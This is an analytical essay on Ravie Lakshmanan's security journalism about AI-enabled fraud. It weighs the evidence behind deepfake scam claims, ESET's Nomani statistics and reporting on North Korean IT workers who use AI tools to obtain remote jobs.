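# Ravie Lakshmanan's reporting on AI-enabled fraud, deepfakes and influence operations

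## Who Ravie Lakshmanan is and how the reports are made

Ravie Lakshmanan is a journalist who covers cybersecurity for The Hacker News, a trade news site for computer security professionals. Much of the job is turning findings published by security companies, police forces and online platforms into news reports. Since at least 2019 the subjects have included deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The Hacker News also covers the North Korean IT worker scheme, in which North Koreans take remote technical jobs abroad under false identities and send the wages to the state, and influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Both depend on personas, which are invented or stolen identities, with a name, photograph and history, used to deceive employers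 or audiences. Because the facts in such reports are second-hand, the reports' reliability depends heavily on whether the writer distinguishes between what a source documented, what it inferred and what it expects.

Lakshmanan's personal website lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Amrita School of Engineering and a dual master's degree in journalism and computer science from Columbia University. Lakshmanan worked as a programmer for Infosys and Goldman Sachs, as a data journalist at Financial Planning, and as a software engineer building news products for the Indian site Scroll.in. The projects on the website include a spam classifier and an analysis of Russian bots and troll accounts on Twitter. Lakshmanan then reported on security for The Next Web, a technology news site, including a story about 265 Indian fake news sites that pushed anti-Pakistan propaganda.

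The website also describes Lakshmanan as "currently" a senior analyst at Logically, a company that investigates disinformation, working on open-source intelligence (research using publicly available material). The page is undated and may well be old. *How Voters are Misinformed*, a Logically report on India's 2023 state elections by Dayal, Hariharan and colleagues, lists Lakshmanan among its five authors, which places the Logically work around 2023 or a little after. It is unclear how long that work lasted. Lakshmanan still works for The Hacker News, whose contact page gives Lakshmanan's address for readers with a lead or a leak.

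### The form of a report

A typical article starts from a government announcement or a threat intelligence report, which is a security or technology company's published account of attackers it has observed. One example, from May 2025, appears on the site's topic page, The Hacker News' *Deepfake*. The article reports that Infoblox, a company that specialises in the internet's domain name system, had identified two groups running investment scams and named them Reckless Rabbit and Ruthless Rabbit. It explains that a Facebook advertisement leads to a fake news story with a celebrity endorsement, which links to a scam platform where a form collects the victim's details. It quotes three Infoblox researchers by name. Sometimes the company supplies its report directly, as the Slovak security company ESET did for *New Investment Scam Leverages AI, Social Media Ads to Target Victims Worldwide* (Lakshmanan,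 2024).

Articles in this form often add related cases. In August 2025, The Hacker News put two North Korean stories under one headline, an email phishing campaign against embassies in South Korea and a count of more than 320 firms reached by the IT worker scheme. Adding cases gives readers context, but it can also make separate findings look like parts of one trend.

A reporter who works this way can read the full document as well as the press release, compare its numbers with last year's, check whether another company describes the same attackers differently, and question the researchers. But the reporter can't examine the underlying evidence, such as the customer data behind a count, the accounts a platform removed, or the recording of a phone call. If the company miscounted, the article will repeat the error. The reporter can also rarely test attribution, the judgement of who carried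 out an attack or campaign. Analysts usually state their level of confidence in that judgement, which a news article may or may not include.

The companies also want the coverage. The Hacker News invites press releases and expert commentary, and Silent Push, a security company, lists ten of Lakshmanan's Hacker News articles from March to May 2025 on its website. Their interest in coverage probably affects which findings get published, since a company has most reason to describe the attacks its own product catches, but it doesn't make the findings false.

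### Staff reports and contributed articles

On its *About* page, The Hacker News calls itself an independent outlet and claims 50 million readers a year. It also sells security companies places in its main news feed. Its *Advertising Deliverables Guidelines* offer an "Organic Article" of up to 3,000 words, which the company writes in the third person and which appears "alongside regular articles". The company may link to its own pages three times and may not mention competitors. The site's editors review these submissions for accuracy, but the guidelines leave the choice of subject and argument largely to the advertiser. A contributed article is one written by a vendor, or by someone on its behalf, rather than by the site's own reporters.

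On the deepfake topic page, these pieces are listed with staff reports, without bylines, and tend to make broader claims. In one that promotes a product from the identity company Beyond Identity, The Hacker News (2024) said that the security firm KnowBe4 "was duped by deepfakes during hiring interviews", whereas iProov (2024), another identity vendor with no motive to play deepfakes down, described a stolen identity and an AI-enhanced stock photograph. A second article, The Hacker News' *Deepfake Defense in the Age of AI*, opens by attributing a 442 percent rise in voice phishing during 2024 to AI, although voice phishing is fraud by phone call and doesn't require AI. The article ends with the same Beyond Identity product and a footer describing the article as "a contributed piece from one of our valued partners".

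The byline is the quickest sign of who wrote an article and for whom. Reprints on another site, such as The Cyber Post's *Chinese Hackers Backdoored MiMi Chat App to Target Windows, Linux, macOS Users*, show the usual practice. News reports carry Lakshmanan's name, while a general piece about hackers for hire carries only "The Hacker News". Copies and lists of articles often omit the byline, and those articles can safely be credited only to the site.

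### Kinds of evidence

Reports on AI-enabled deception draw on evidence of very different strength.

- A forensic examination of a recording, a device or a piece of code can show that software produced a voice or that a certain program ran, as long as somebody kept the material.
- A victim's account is good evidence of what the victim heard, believed and did, and poor evidence of how the attacker did it.
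- A detection count, the number of times a security company's products blocked a threat, can show change among that company's customers. It depends on where they are: most of ESET's detections of the Nomani investment scam, The Hacker News (2025) reported, came from Czechia, Japan, Slovakia, Spain and Poland.
- Court records set out what prosecutors allege and, after a plea or a verdict, what a court accepted. They can document payments, or the running of a laptop farm (a home or office where a helper keeps employers' laptops running so that a remote worker abroad appears to be local), but only for the people whom the authorities caught.
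- A platform's view of its own accounts can reveal which accounts worked together and what their users typed. Outsiders can seldom repeat the analysis, and it covers little of what happened elsewhere.

### The cloned voice of 2019

An early story by Lakshmanan shows how these distinctions can blur. *Fraudsters deepfake CEO's voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (The Next Web, 2019) reports that criminals used AI software to imitate the head of a German company on the phone. They persuaded the chief executive of its British subsidiary, an energy firm, to wire $243,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary within the hour. The money then moved on to Mexico and elsewhere. When the criminals asked for a second payment, the executive refused. The insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the loss. The Next Web's author page, *All Articles By Ravie Lakshmanan*, confirms the byline.

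Lakshmanan credited the story to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). Nearly all of that article's information about the crime came from one man, Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at Euler Hermes. The British executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Kirsch believed that the criminals had used commercial voice-generating software, and he tried one such product on his own voice and found the result convincing. His test shows only that his explanation was possible, and a skilled human mimic would fit the executive's account about as well.

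Drew Harwell of The Washington Post, whom FlowingData (2019) names as the reporter, wrote a follow-up with new details from the insurer, Euler Hermes. In the Daily Herald's reprint, *An AI first*, Euler Hermes spokeswoman Antje Wolters said the call was not recorded. She still attributed the voice to software, though the insurer did not know which software. The claim that the voice was synthetic therefore rests on a victim's memory and an insurer's inference, without a forensic examination of the call.

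Lakshmanan wrote before the follow-up appeared and could not have known about the missing recording. But there was already doubt in the Journal's article, which states the use of AI as fact in its opening sentence and later softens this to "appears to have used" and to what Kirsch "believes". Lakshmanan wrote without qualification that the criminals "sought the help of commercially available voice-generating AI software", but hedged smaller points, writing that the incident "supposedly" happened in March and that the executive "is said to" have suspected nothing. *Scammers deepfake CEO's voice to talk underling into $243,000 transfer*, a retelling of the same Journal story by the security company Sophos, was looser in tone but kept the more important caveat: "If this turns out to indeed be a deepfake audio scam".

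Lakshmanan's account differs from the Journal's in two other details. He called this the "first ever case" of AI voice fraud. The Journal had reported only that several officials knew of no earlier one, and Philipp Amann of Europol, the European police agency, told the paper it was unclear whether others had gone unreported. Symantec, a security company, later told the Post of at least three cases of mimicked executives, but didn't say whether this was one of them. Lakshmanan also wrote that the companies' names were withheld because of an ongoing investigation, but Kirsch had told the Journal that the police investigation was over. Computing's *Cyber criminals use AI to mimic CEO's voice* also said the case was under investigation, so the mistake may come from an easy misreading or from an earlier version of the Journal's text.

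About half of the article is about what might happen next. Lakshmanan predicted that the case was unlikely to remain isolated, that such attacks were "bound to increase in frequency" if they proved successful, and that better tools would bring more criminals to them. Amann had made a similar remark about success in the Journal, and had also said that an increase was hard to predict. Lakshmanan's predictions are reasonable guesses and are worded as guesses. The article supports them with a warning issued that July by Israel's National Cyber Directorate about AI impersonation of executives, which is evidence more of official concern than of attacks.

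Lakshmanan's advice to check spoken instructions by "a follow-up email or other alternative means" holds up less well given the later details. According to the Post, the fake executive had sent the payment details by email, so another email from the same source would have reassured the victim. The fraud ended when the victim phoned his real boss and the impostor rang again during the call. Sophos's advice to make the call yourself was better.

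The article's one statistic about how common synthetic voices were is wrong. Lakshmanan wrote that Pindrop, a company that sells protection against phone fraud, had found that voice fraud rose by 350 percent between 2013 and 2017, and that 1 in 638 calls was "reported to be synthetically created". The 350 percent is right, but 1 in 638 was the rate for fraudulent calls of every kind. In its 2018 press release, Pindrop wrote that voice channel fraud had "increased by 47 percent, or one in every 638 calls". No Jitter, a trade site that summarised the full report, gave the 2013 rate as 1 in 2,900. An increase from 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 638 is roughly 355 percent, so the 638 figure is the end of the fraud series that Lakshmanan had just cited. A year later, in *Annual Report Spotlights Latest Security Threats and Trends*, Pindrop gave 1 in 685 for 2018 and called it the "fraud rate".

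Lakshmanan's sentence would be true only if every fraudulent call that Pindrop counted had used a synthetic voice. Pindrop's release listed voice synthesis as one of several techniques, along with imitation, replayed recordings and voice-modification software. That list appears close to the 638 figure, which may have caused the confusion. Computing misreported the number differently, as "one in every 638 fraudulent calls". In November 2019, Pindrop still expected synthetic voices to reach call centres in the near future, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop report finds 90 voice fraud attacks occur every minute*.

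Without that figure, the article's only evidence that criminals were already using cloned voices is one insurance claim. Kirsch told the Journal that Euler Hermes had handled no other claim involving AI. The article's prediction held up better than the figure. Pindrop's *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025), which counts deepfakes separately from fraud in general, describes synthetic voice fraud as scattered in early 2023 and surging afterwards. If one vendor's call-centre data are a fair guide, Lakshmanan was right about the direction but about four years early.

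## Deepfake scams: investigations of single attacks and counts of scam advertisements

The insurer in the 2019 voice fraud had no recording of the call. Security companies that investigate newer deepfake calls usually have better evidence because they can examine the victim's computer. But a hacked computer is much more likely to hold the malicious software than the video the victim watched, so an investigator may be able to identify every program the attackers installed and still not know whether the faces were synthetic.

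A series of reports covers fake video calls that North Korean hackers used against people who work in cryptocurrency. The companies that investigated the calls agree on most of the method but disagree about the video.

### The call of June 2025

On 11 June 2025, Huntress, a security company that monitors its clients' computers for intruders, heard from a partner that someone at a cryptocurrency foundation had downloaded a suspicious Zoom extension. Huntress published its investigation a week later and described the attack as follows.

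1. A contact from outside the foundation wrote to the employee on Telegram, a messaging app, asked for a meeting and sent a link to the scheduling service Calendly.
2. The booking looked like a Google Meet call, but the link led to a fake Zoom site that the attackers controlled.
3. Several weeks later, the employee joined a group call with "several deepfakes of known senior leadership within their company" and some outsiders.
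4. The employee's microphone didn't work, and the deepfakes recommended a Zoom extension to fix it.
5. A link to the extension arrived on Telegram. The file was a script that opened a genuine Zoom page and then, after more than 10,500 blank lines, fetched malicious software.

Huntress reproduced the calendar file and the script as evidence of the invitation and the download. It recovered eight malicious programs from the employee's Mac, including one that recorded keystrokes and one that collected cryptocurrency files. It could not recover the program that the script fetched, so it analysed a version from VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files, and disclosed the substitution.

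Huntress offered no recording or screenshot of the call and no analysis of the faces. It installed its monitoring software only after the partner contacted it, so the software can't have observed the meeting. The description of the call presumably comes from the employee, although Huntress doesn't attribute it to anyone. An employee can say which executives seemed to be on the call, and the executives can confirm that they weren't there, but none of them can establish how the attackers made the video.

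The Hacker News' *Deepfake Zoom Scam* presented the "deepfaked company executives" as fact in its first sentence. Further down, it wrote that the employee "is said to have joined" the meeting, which hedges the attendance but not the deepfakes. The article on the 2019 fraud had the same fault, but this time the source, Huntress, was as definite as the article. Huntress therefore bears most of the responsibility, though a reporter could still have asked how it knew the executives were deepfaked.

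### Recordings of earlier victims

Four months later, *Crypto wasted* (2025), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, gave a different explanation for very similar calls. Kaspersky named the campaign GhostCall and attributed it to BlueNoroff, the North Korean group that Huntress had blamed for the June attack. The attackers again led targets through Telegram, Calendly and a fake Zoom site to a supposed audio problem and a malicious update.

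The fake meeting page, which Kaspersky had examined, asks visitors to turn on their cameras, then sends the attackers a piece of the webcam video every second. The attackers replay this footage to later targets, who see what looks like another participant. Kaspersky concluded that the videos were "genuine recordings of this threat's other actual victims rather than deepfakes", although many victims had assumed they were AI-generated.

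This weakens the deepfake claim from June but doesn't refute it. Kaspersky listed Huntress among the companies that had already disclosed information about GhostCall, so Kaspersky apparently saw the June attack as part of the same campaign. If many victims of that campaign thought real footage was AI-generated, the foundation's employee may have too.

However, the June call doesn't match GhostCall well. In GhostCall, an error message appears on the page after a few seconds and the page supplies the download. A replayed recording can't respond to anyone, but the people on the June call reportedly told the employee what to install, and the link came separately through Telegram. They also looked like the employee's own bosses, so the attackers would have needed footage of them. Replay could still explain the call if the instructions were typed and the bosses had been earlier victims, but Huntress's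 account is too brief to settle this.

The Hacker News' *GhostCall and GhostHire* (2025) quoted Kaspersky's "rather than deepfakes" sentence near the top. It named Huntress among the companies that had documented the activity, but didn't mention that Huntress had reported deepfakes or that The Hacker News had put them in a headline that June. It also left out the detail that would have helped readers most, Kaspersky's remark about victims who mistook real video for AI. The Hacker News could easily have compared the two accounts, since both were already on its site.

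Kaspersky found that the GhostCall attackers had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to enhance some participants' profile pictures, and The Hacker News reported this. Kaspersky then announced the research under a headline about "AI-driven tools", which could easily lead a reader to expect deepfakes, even though its researchers had ruled them out.

### A reported deepfake

*UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, February 2026) describes an attack on a financial technology company. Inman and Hernandez work for Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, which calls the attackers UNC1069. The attackers took over a cryptocurrency executive's Telegram account and used it to invite the victim to a fake Zoom meeting. The victim reported seeing a video of another company's chief executive that appeared to be a deepfake.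 Mandiant found no forensic evidence to confirm this.

Mandiant investigated the rest of the attack thoroughly. It recovered the fake meeting page, including the commands the victim had run to repair the supposed audio fault. The Mac had no security monitoring product, but its built-in antivirus log preserved the times and file paths of malicious programs, including some the attackers had deleted. Mandiant used this evidence to work out the order of events and identify seven families of malware. Inman and Hernandez distinguished this evidence from the video, and wrote that an earlier, similar incident had also "allegedly" involved deepfakes.

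Their title is worded less carefully than their text, although "AI-Enabled" doesn't depend on this one call. They wrote that the group was known to use AI to edit images or videos for such approaches, and that it used Google's Gemini model for research and to develop its tools.

The headline of The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked UNC1069 Uses AI Lures to Attack Cryptocurrency Organizations* simplified the claim further. The article's opening, which OffSeq's page of the same name reproduces, quotes Mandiant's phrase "reported usage of AI-generated" video. The only caveat there is the word "reported", and a summary on the aggregator Briefly dropped it and listed "AI-generated video deepfakes" among the methods used. The word also leaves out part of what Mandiant knew, since readers learn that somebody mentioned AI video but not that investigators were unable to confirm it.

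### Overlapping names

The group names are not enough evidence that these cases were the work of one team that changed its technique. Each security company groups attacks by the evidence it has and chooses its own names, so two names may refer to the same people or only some of the same people. Huntress equated BlueNoroff with TA444, Sapphire Sleet and CageyChameleon, while Mandiant wrote only that BlueNoroff "overlaps with" UNC1069.

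Lists of aliases hide such differences. The GhostCall article listed APT38 and CryptoCore as other names for BlueNoroff. In June, The Hacker News had quoted an assessment by another security company, DTEX, that APT38 had probably split into two groups, CryptoCore and TraderTraitor. The same June article attributed the TraderTraitor thefts, including the hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, to BlueNoroff, although DTEX placed Sapphire Sleet, one of BlueNoroff's aliases, in CryptoCore. The summary of the UNC1069 article also lists CryptoCore as an alias of UNC1069. A reader who followed the aliases would conclude that UNC1069 and BlueNoroff are the same group, which Mandiant did not claim.

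The conflicting accounts of the video could therefore reflect different teams, a change of method, or victims who couldn't tell what they were watching.

### Files from the attackers' server

The best evidence about the video comes from an attack on a North American cryptocurrency company that began on 23 January 2026. The security company Arctic Wolf attributes the attack to BlueNoroff with high confidence in *BlueNoroff Uses ClickFix, Fileless PowerShell, and AI-Generated Fake Zoom Meetings*. Arctic Wolf recovered more than 950 files from the server where the attackers kept media for their fake meetings, so it could study the material directly instead of relying on anyone's memory of a call.

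Many of the videos were genuine webcam footage of earlier victims, as Kaspersky had described. Eight still images came from GPT-4o. Each carried a signed record of its origin, which OpenAI attaches to pictures its software generates and which is hard to forge or alter unnoticed. Seven were portraits named after real people, and the eighth was a meeting icon.

Arctic Wolf also described composite videos, in which the attackers put an AI-generated face on an operator's recorded movements, but it inferred this from file names and metadata. Each portrait had a companion video of the same name, and other traces showed screen recordings and editing in Adobe Premiere Pro. But GPT-4o's image generator was the only AI system that Arctic Wolf detected in the files, and none of the attackers' other software that it listed was designed to animate a still face. Converting the videos may have erased the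 traces of such a tool. Arctic Wolf also ties 73 videos to the main editing project in one place and 117 in another. The composites are plausible, but much less certain than the stolen footage or the eight images.

BlueNoroff had real recordings and AI-generated portraits on the same server. The source videos date from May 2025 onwards, so production had started by the time of Huntress's case, but the files don't show what the foundation's employee saw. They suggest that live deepfakes weren't necessary, because the recovered meeting pages played prepared clips and highlighted a random "active speaker" every few seconds. Advice to look for glitches in a face doesn't help when the video is real footage of an acquaintance.

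### Nomani and the 62 percent

None of these investigations can show how common deepfake scams are. News reports on that question often use detection counts, and ESET's counts for the Nomani scam show that a percentage can leave out a lot of information.

Nomani, a play on "no money", is ESET's name for a family of scams that begin with social media advertisements. An advertisement may show a deepfake of a celebrity or use the brand of a known company. It leads to a page that collects contact details, and the fraudsters then phone the victim to sell a non-existent investment. If the victim asks for the supposed profits, the fraudsters demand fees and identity documents. Some victims later receive offers to recover their money for another payment, made in the name of Europol or Interpol. AI helps attract victims, but much of the persuasion happens by phone.

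In December 2024, Lakshmanan reported in The Hacker News (2024) that the scam "grew by over 335%" between the first and second halves of that year. In December 2025, The Hacker News reported a further rise of 62 percent and used the verb "surges" in the headline. The second article also reported that detections had dropped 37 percent in the latest half-year, but it mentioned the drop in its twelfth paragraph and gave the figure in its thirteenth. People who read only the headlines and opening paragraphs of both articles would probably think the scam was still growing quickly.

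Taken together, the percentages imply that detections rose until the first half of 2025 and then fell. If detections in that half are set at 100, the second half had 63 and the whole year 163. If 163 is 62 percent more than the 2024 total, that total was about 101. The second half of 2024 had 335 percent more detections than the first, or 4.35 times as many, so the 101 divides into roughly 19 and 82.

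| Half-year | Detections (first half of 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 19 |
| Second half of 2024 | 82 |
| First half of 2025 | 100 |
| Second half of 2025 | 63 |

On these figures, the latest half-year was about 23 percent below the same period a year earlier. The annual increase came entirely from the first half of 2025, which ESET compared with the months when the scam had barely appeared in its data.

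The two series appear comparable. ESET (2024) and ESET (2025) both track the scam under the label HTML/Nomani, count detections, and define the second half of the year as June to November. An ESET news release confirms that the 335 percent refers to detections. One ESET summary page gives 250 percent instead, without explanation, but this hardly changes the result, since the second half of 2024 would then be about 78. The latest half-year is lower than the same period of 2024 as long as the rise was above about 68 percent. The table is still an estimate, because ESET's chapters on Nomani give percentages and trend lines but no half-yearly totals.

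The 335 percent figure is also weak, because a large percentage increase means little when the starting period is nearly empty. ESET wrote that Nomani "initially spiked in May 2024", the last month of ESET's first half-year, and its chart starts in that month. In the extreme case, where all the first-half detections came in May, the figure would compare six months with one, and the average month in the second half would have been about 27 percent below May. ESET mentioned the May spike and the 335 percent in the same sentence, but Lakshmanan's article included only the percentage.

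ESET also played down the later fall. Its chapter on Nomani gives the 37 percent figure in the third paragraph and calls it "a hint of improvement", the foreword describes the trend as "declining slightly", and ESET's web summary refers to "a small decrease". The Hacker News did print the figure, but a headline about a fall of more than a third would have been equally accurate and more up to date.

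### What a blocked link measures

The Hacker News also called the fall "an indication that the attackers are likely being forced to revamp their tactics" by law enforcement. ESET's chapter doesn't make that connection. ESET engineer Ondřej Novotný noted that banks and police had stepped up their efforts, but he didn't link this to the 37 percent fall.

The article also describes changes in the scammers' methods that could explain a fall in detections even if the number of victims stayed the same or grew. According to ESET, the scammers had begun to collect victims' details through the social networks' own forms and surveys instead of outside websites. They also ran advertisements for only a few hours and sent visitors who didn't fit their target to harmless pages. All of these changes leave fewer malicious links for ESET's software to find and block.

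In 2025, ESET recorded hundreds of thousands of Nomani detections, involving more than 64,000 web addresses. Each detection is a blocked threat, so the customer probably escaped the scam. One person can set off several detections, and people without ESET's software set off none. The Hacker News reported the number of addresses, which measures how many scam pages ESET found. ESET's two chapters on Nomani don't estimate the number of victims or their losses, which would require complaints to police or banks and the amounts lost.

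The figures aren't counts of deepfakes either, because the Nomani label also covers advertisements that rely on a stolen brand and scams that sell miracle supplements. ESET based its claim that the deepfakes had improved on its own viewing of the advertisements. In 2024 it noted low resolution, unnatural breathing and poor synchronisation of sound and picture, and a year later it found that all three had improved. These observations are useful evidence about quality, though they aren't measurements, and The Hacker News reported them in ESET's words. The article also made clear that the evidence for AI-written scam pages was thin, consisting of checkbox symbols in the code comments.

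The Hacker News was less careful with two other qualifications. ESET warned that many of the countries with the most detections are ones where its products are widely used, which "might introduce bias into the statistics", but The Hacker News listed the countries without this warning. It then cited a Reuters investigation, which reported that Meta had expected about $16 billion, or 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, from advertisements for scams and banned goods, and wrote that this showed "the humongous scale of the problem". Nomani accounts for an unknown part of that sum. The Hacker News also left out Meta's reply that the 10 percent was "rough and overly-inclusive", which ESET included when it cited the same investigation.

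## North Korean IT workers: court records and company observations

ESET could count blocked links but not victims, whereas the North Korean IT worker scheme is easier to document because every successful fraud involves an employer, a laptop and a wage. American prosecutors have also charged many of the people involved, so readers can check parts of the reporting against court records. AI's role is harder to establish, and most claims about it come from security and technology companies.

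### CrowdStrike's count

In August 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found more than 320 incidents in twelve months in which North Koreans posing as remote workers infiltrated companies, 220 percent more than the year before. The figure refers to incidents in the article's text but to companies in its headline ("320+ Firms"). CrowdStrike seems to have used both units. CrowdStrike (2025) wrote "320+ companies" in its press release, but CyberScoop, a security news site that covered the company's briefing, reported that CrowdStrike had investigated more than 320 incidents. The number of companies may be smaller than the number of incidents, since an employer that hired two such workers could account for two incidents.

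The 220 percent probably comes from a comparison with the previous year's report, in which CrowdStrike (2024) put the number of infiltrated companies at over 100. A 220 percent increase from 100 gives 320. Both figures are rounded minimums, and one may be a count of companies and the other a count of incidents.

More investigations don't necessarily mean more infiltrations, either, because employers who have heard of the scheme are more likely to look for it and to call in an investigator. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which sells security training, announced that it had hired a North Korean by mistake. Grimes wrote in a KnowBe4 white paper, *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere!*, that over a dozen other companies got in touch within weeks about similar hires or applications.

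None of these figures measures how often the workers used AI, but CrowdStrike said in its press release that they infiltrated companies "using GenAI accelerated attacks". The headline of Gerut's Fortune article, *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months* (2025), continued "with gen AI weaponized at every stage of the hiring process".

The Hacker News was more careful, writing that the scheme "is believed to use" AI coding assistants and translation tools. It also quoted CrowdStrike's statement that the workers "reportedly use real-time deepfake technology" in interviews. CrowdStrike's "reportedly" suggests that the company was relying on other people's accounts of the deepfakes, since the same sentence mentions AI-written CVs and coding tools without any hedge. The article mistakenly gives VSCodium, a code editor, as an example of an AI coding assistant,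 a small error perhaps copied from CrowdStrike.

A newer CrowdStrike figure covers April 2025 to May 2026. Famous Chollima, CrowdStrike's name for the group behind the scheme, accounted for nearly half of state-sponsored activity against the technology sector in that period, according to The Truth International's *CrowdStrike Report Flags Growing Pyongyang-Linked Threat*. Because this is a share, it can rise when other states' hackers become less active, and it isn't directly comparable with the 320 incidents. It may also cover more than the IT workers. The Hacker News' topic page *North Korea* gives Famous Chollima as another name for Contagious Interview, a campaign that uses fake job offers to infect software developers' computers. If CrowdStrike uses the name in the same way, its figure includes those attacks as well as the IT workers' fraud.

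### Identities and applications

The workers steal, rent, buy or invent their identities. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, pleaded guilty in November 2025 to a scheme that sold the stolen identities of US citizens to IT workers, helping them get jobs at 40 American companies. The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that he had been sentenced to five years in prison.

The evidence that workers use AI is strongest at this stage because altered pictures survive. In October 2024 Microsoft found a public repository containing original and AI-enhanced photographs of suspected workers, along with their CVs, email accounts and payment records. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (the company's name for the group) concluded that workers appeared to use Faceswap to put their own faces on stolen documents. They also used AI to place themselves in more professional settings, and two of the CVs showed the same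 person against different backgrounds. The Hacker News (2026) accurately reported the Faceswap finding in March 2026, after Microsoft had repeated it in a newer report.

In a later experiment, researchers invented a cryptocurrency start-up and hired three people they believed to be North Korean operatives, The Hacker News reported in August 2026. The hires appeared to use both AI and older methods to disguise their identities. The first sent a driving licence whose metadata showed processing by Google's Gemini model. The researchers also reported finding a SynthID watermark, an invisible marker that Google adds to images its AI tools create or edit. This hire's papers were suspicious even without forensic analysis, because the person claimed to live in Texas but supplied a Californian licence and a New York bank account. The third hire sent a genuine iPhone photograph of somebody else's licence,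 with the location data removed.

Microsoft (2026) reported that workers used AI when applying for jobs to list names for a given nationality, suggest email addresses and extract the required skills from job advertisements. Its sample prompts, such as a request for 100 Greek names, illustrate what workers "might use" and aren't quotations. The Hacker News' March article also covered a report in which the security company Flare and IBM's X-Force team found that workers used Google Translate to read job descriptions and ChatGPT's replies.

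Nisos' *DPRK Employment Fraud Is Targeting Crypto Companies* describes an apparent network of at least 20 North Korean IT workers that applied for roughly 160,000 positions, or up to 8,000 each. AI would make it easier to apply for so many jobs, but the total doesn't show how much of the work AI did.

In April 2026 Microsoft published evidence from the logs of Workday, software that many employers use for recruitment and payroll. People using accounts and internet addresses that Microsoft had linked to the scheme looked up vacancies and applied for jobs. Some were hired, and used the same infrastructure to set up their pay. The logs are direct evidence of applications and hires, but for the use of AI Microsoft only referred back to its March report.

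Okta, which sells software for logging in to workplace systems, tracked people whom US authorities and trusted third parties had identified as North Korean agents, and noted which online services they used. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* lists services that test CVs against employers' automated filters, conduct mock interviews, manage several people's messages and teach programming. Many of the people Okta tracked were facilitators, who support the workers from the countries where the jobs are.

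Okta acknowledged that it couldn't see what facilitators did "beyond the login page" and called its explanations hypotheses. For example, it saw them sign in to a mock interview service but was guessing that they tested deepfakes there. The login records show that facilitators were interested in these services but don't establish Okta's broader conclusion that AI plays "an integral role" in how North Koreans get jobs.

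### Interviews

Companies have published less evidence of live deepfakes than of altered photographs. In *Jasper Sleet*, Microsoft wrote that workers were experimenting with voice-changing software, but that it hadn't seen anyone combine AI voice and video. By March 2026, Microsoft had seen workers use voice changers in interviews to mask their accents. It also listed deepfake video among the methods it had observed attackers in general using, though its specific examples for the IT workers involved only photographs and voices. Okta wrote that suspected North Korean personas "have been recorded" using live deepfakes, but didn't say who made the recordings.

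More simply, the workers can also send someone else to the interview. In *KnowBe4 Interviews a Fake North Korean Employee* (2025), Grimes recalled one applicant who had a heavy accent on the phone and was apparently replaced on Zoom by a fluent Pakistani speaker. Another suspected North Korean, "Mario", had the same voice on Zoom as on the phone, with a strong accent. Mario repeated each question for 5 to 15 seconds before answering, which convinced Grimes that someone was typing the questions into a search engine or an AI tool. That inference is reasonable, but Grimes couldn't see which was being used. Despite this apparent help, Mario went along with a false statement that Bill Gates was still chief executive of Microsoft.

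### What happened at KnowBe4

In October 2024, the contributed article for Beyond Identity on The Hacker News blamed deepfaked interviews for KnowBe4's own hire.

Three months earlier, Sjouwerman (2024), then KnowBe4's chief executive, gave a different account in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*. He wrote that staff had interviewed the applicant by video four times and confirmed that the person matched the photograph on the application. The applicant was "a real person using a valid but stolen US-based identity". Background checks came back clear because the identity belonged to a real American. The photograph was a stock picture altered with AI.

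Grimes explained that someone had put the applicant's own face onto the stock picture, so that the applicant appeared in glasses and formal clothes. The applicant could then join the video interviews without a disguise and still match the photograph. The contributed article wrongly described the edited photograph as a faked interview.

There is no sign of a live deepfake in the interviews, though neither KnowBe4 account mentions a forensic analysis that could rule one out completely. KnowBe4 also had little reason to hide a deepfake. Blaming a sophisticated one would probably make a training company look less careless than admitting that its background checks missed a stolen identity.

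KnowBe4 caught the worker after, on 15 July 2024, its security software flagged attempts to install malware on the laptop. Staff cut the machine off about 25 minutes later. The worker had also asked the company to send the laptop to an address that didn't appear on the application.

### Laptop farms and daily work

That request is a normal part of the scheme, since the machine has to reach a laptop farm, and none of the setup requires AI. A helper at the farm either installs remote-access software or connects a small device that relays the keyboard, screen and mouse to the worker, who is often in China or Russia.

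Login locations can still expose a worker. The Hacker News's March 2026 article describes a remote employee who started on 15 August 2025 and lost the job ten days later, after repeated logins from China. The article calls this an "unsuccessful attempt" at infiltration, although the worker had been on the payroll.

AI is more useful for the job itself. Microsoft reported that workers use it to translate messages, draft replies to colleagues, answer technical questions and generate code. The Hacker News' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions DPRK IT-Worker Scheme* (2025) quotes a stronger finding from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude: "complete dependency on AI to function in technical roles". Anthropic said the workers didn't seem able to write code or communicate professionally without Claude.

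Anthropic is well placed to know what workers asked Claude to do, but less well placed to know what they could have done without it or how they performed in their jobs. It cited "public reporting" for its claim that they kept jobs at Fortune 500 companies, and The Hacker News kept that qualification. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Charged with Alleged Scheme to Generate Revenue for North Korean Government* (2025) similarly alleges that overseas operatives used stolen identities to get jobs at companies including Fortune 500 firms, but this doesn't show that the people Anthropic observed held such jobs.

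Other companies disagree about the workers' ability. In *Jasper Sleet*, Microsoft called them "highly skilled" and noted that some victims had counted them among their most talented employees. Grimes also said they had strong development skills, whereas Okta described them as "minimally skilled". The companies could be describing different people. North Korea has thousands of such workers, and Anthropic sees only those who use Claude, so it may mostly notice the least able of them. AI may also have let weaker programmers join a scheme that already had good ones.

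### Wages, theft and the court record

The North Korean government keeps up to 90 percent of the IT workers' wages, according to a US Treasury statement quoted in Lakshmanan (2025), *U.S. Sanctions North Korean IT Worker Network Supporting WMD Programs*. A repost of the article carries Lakshmanan's byline.

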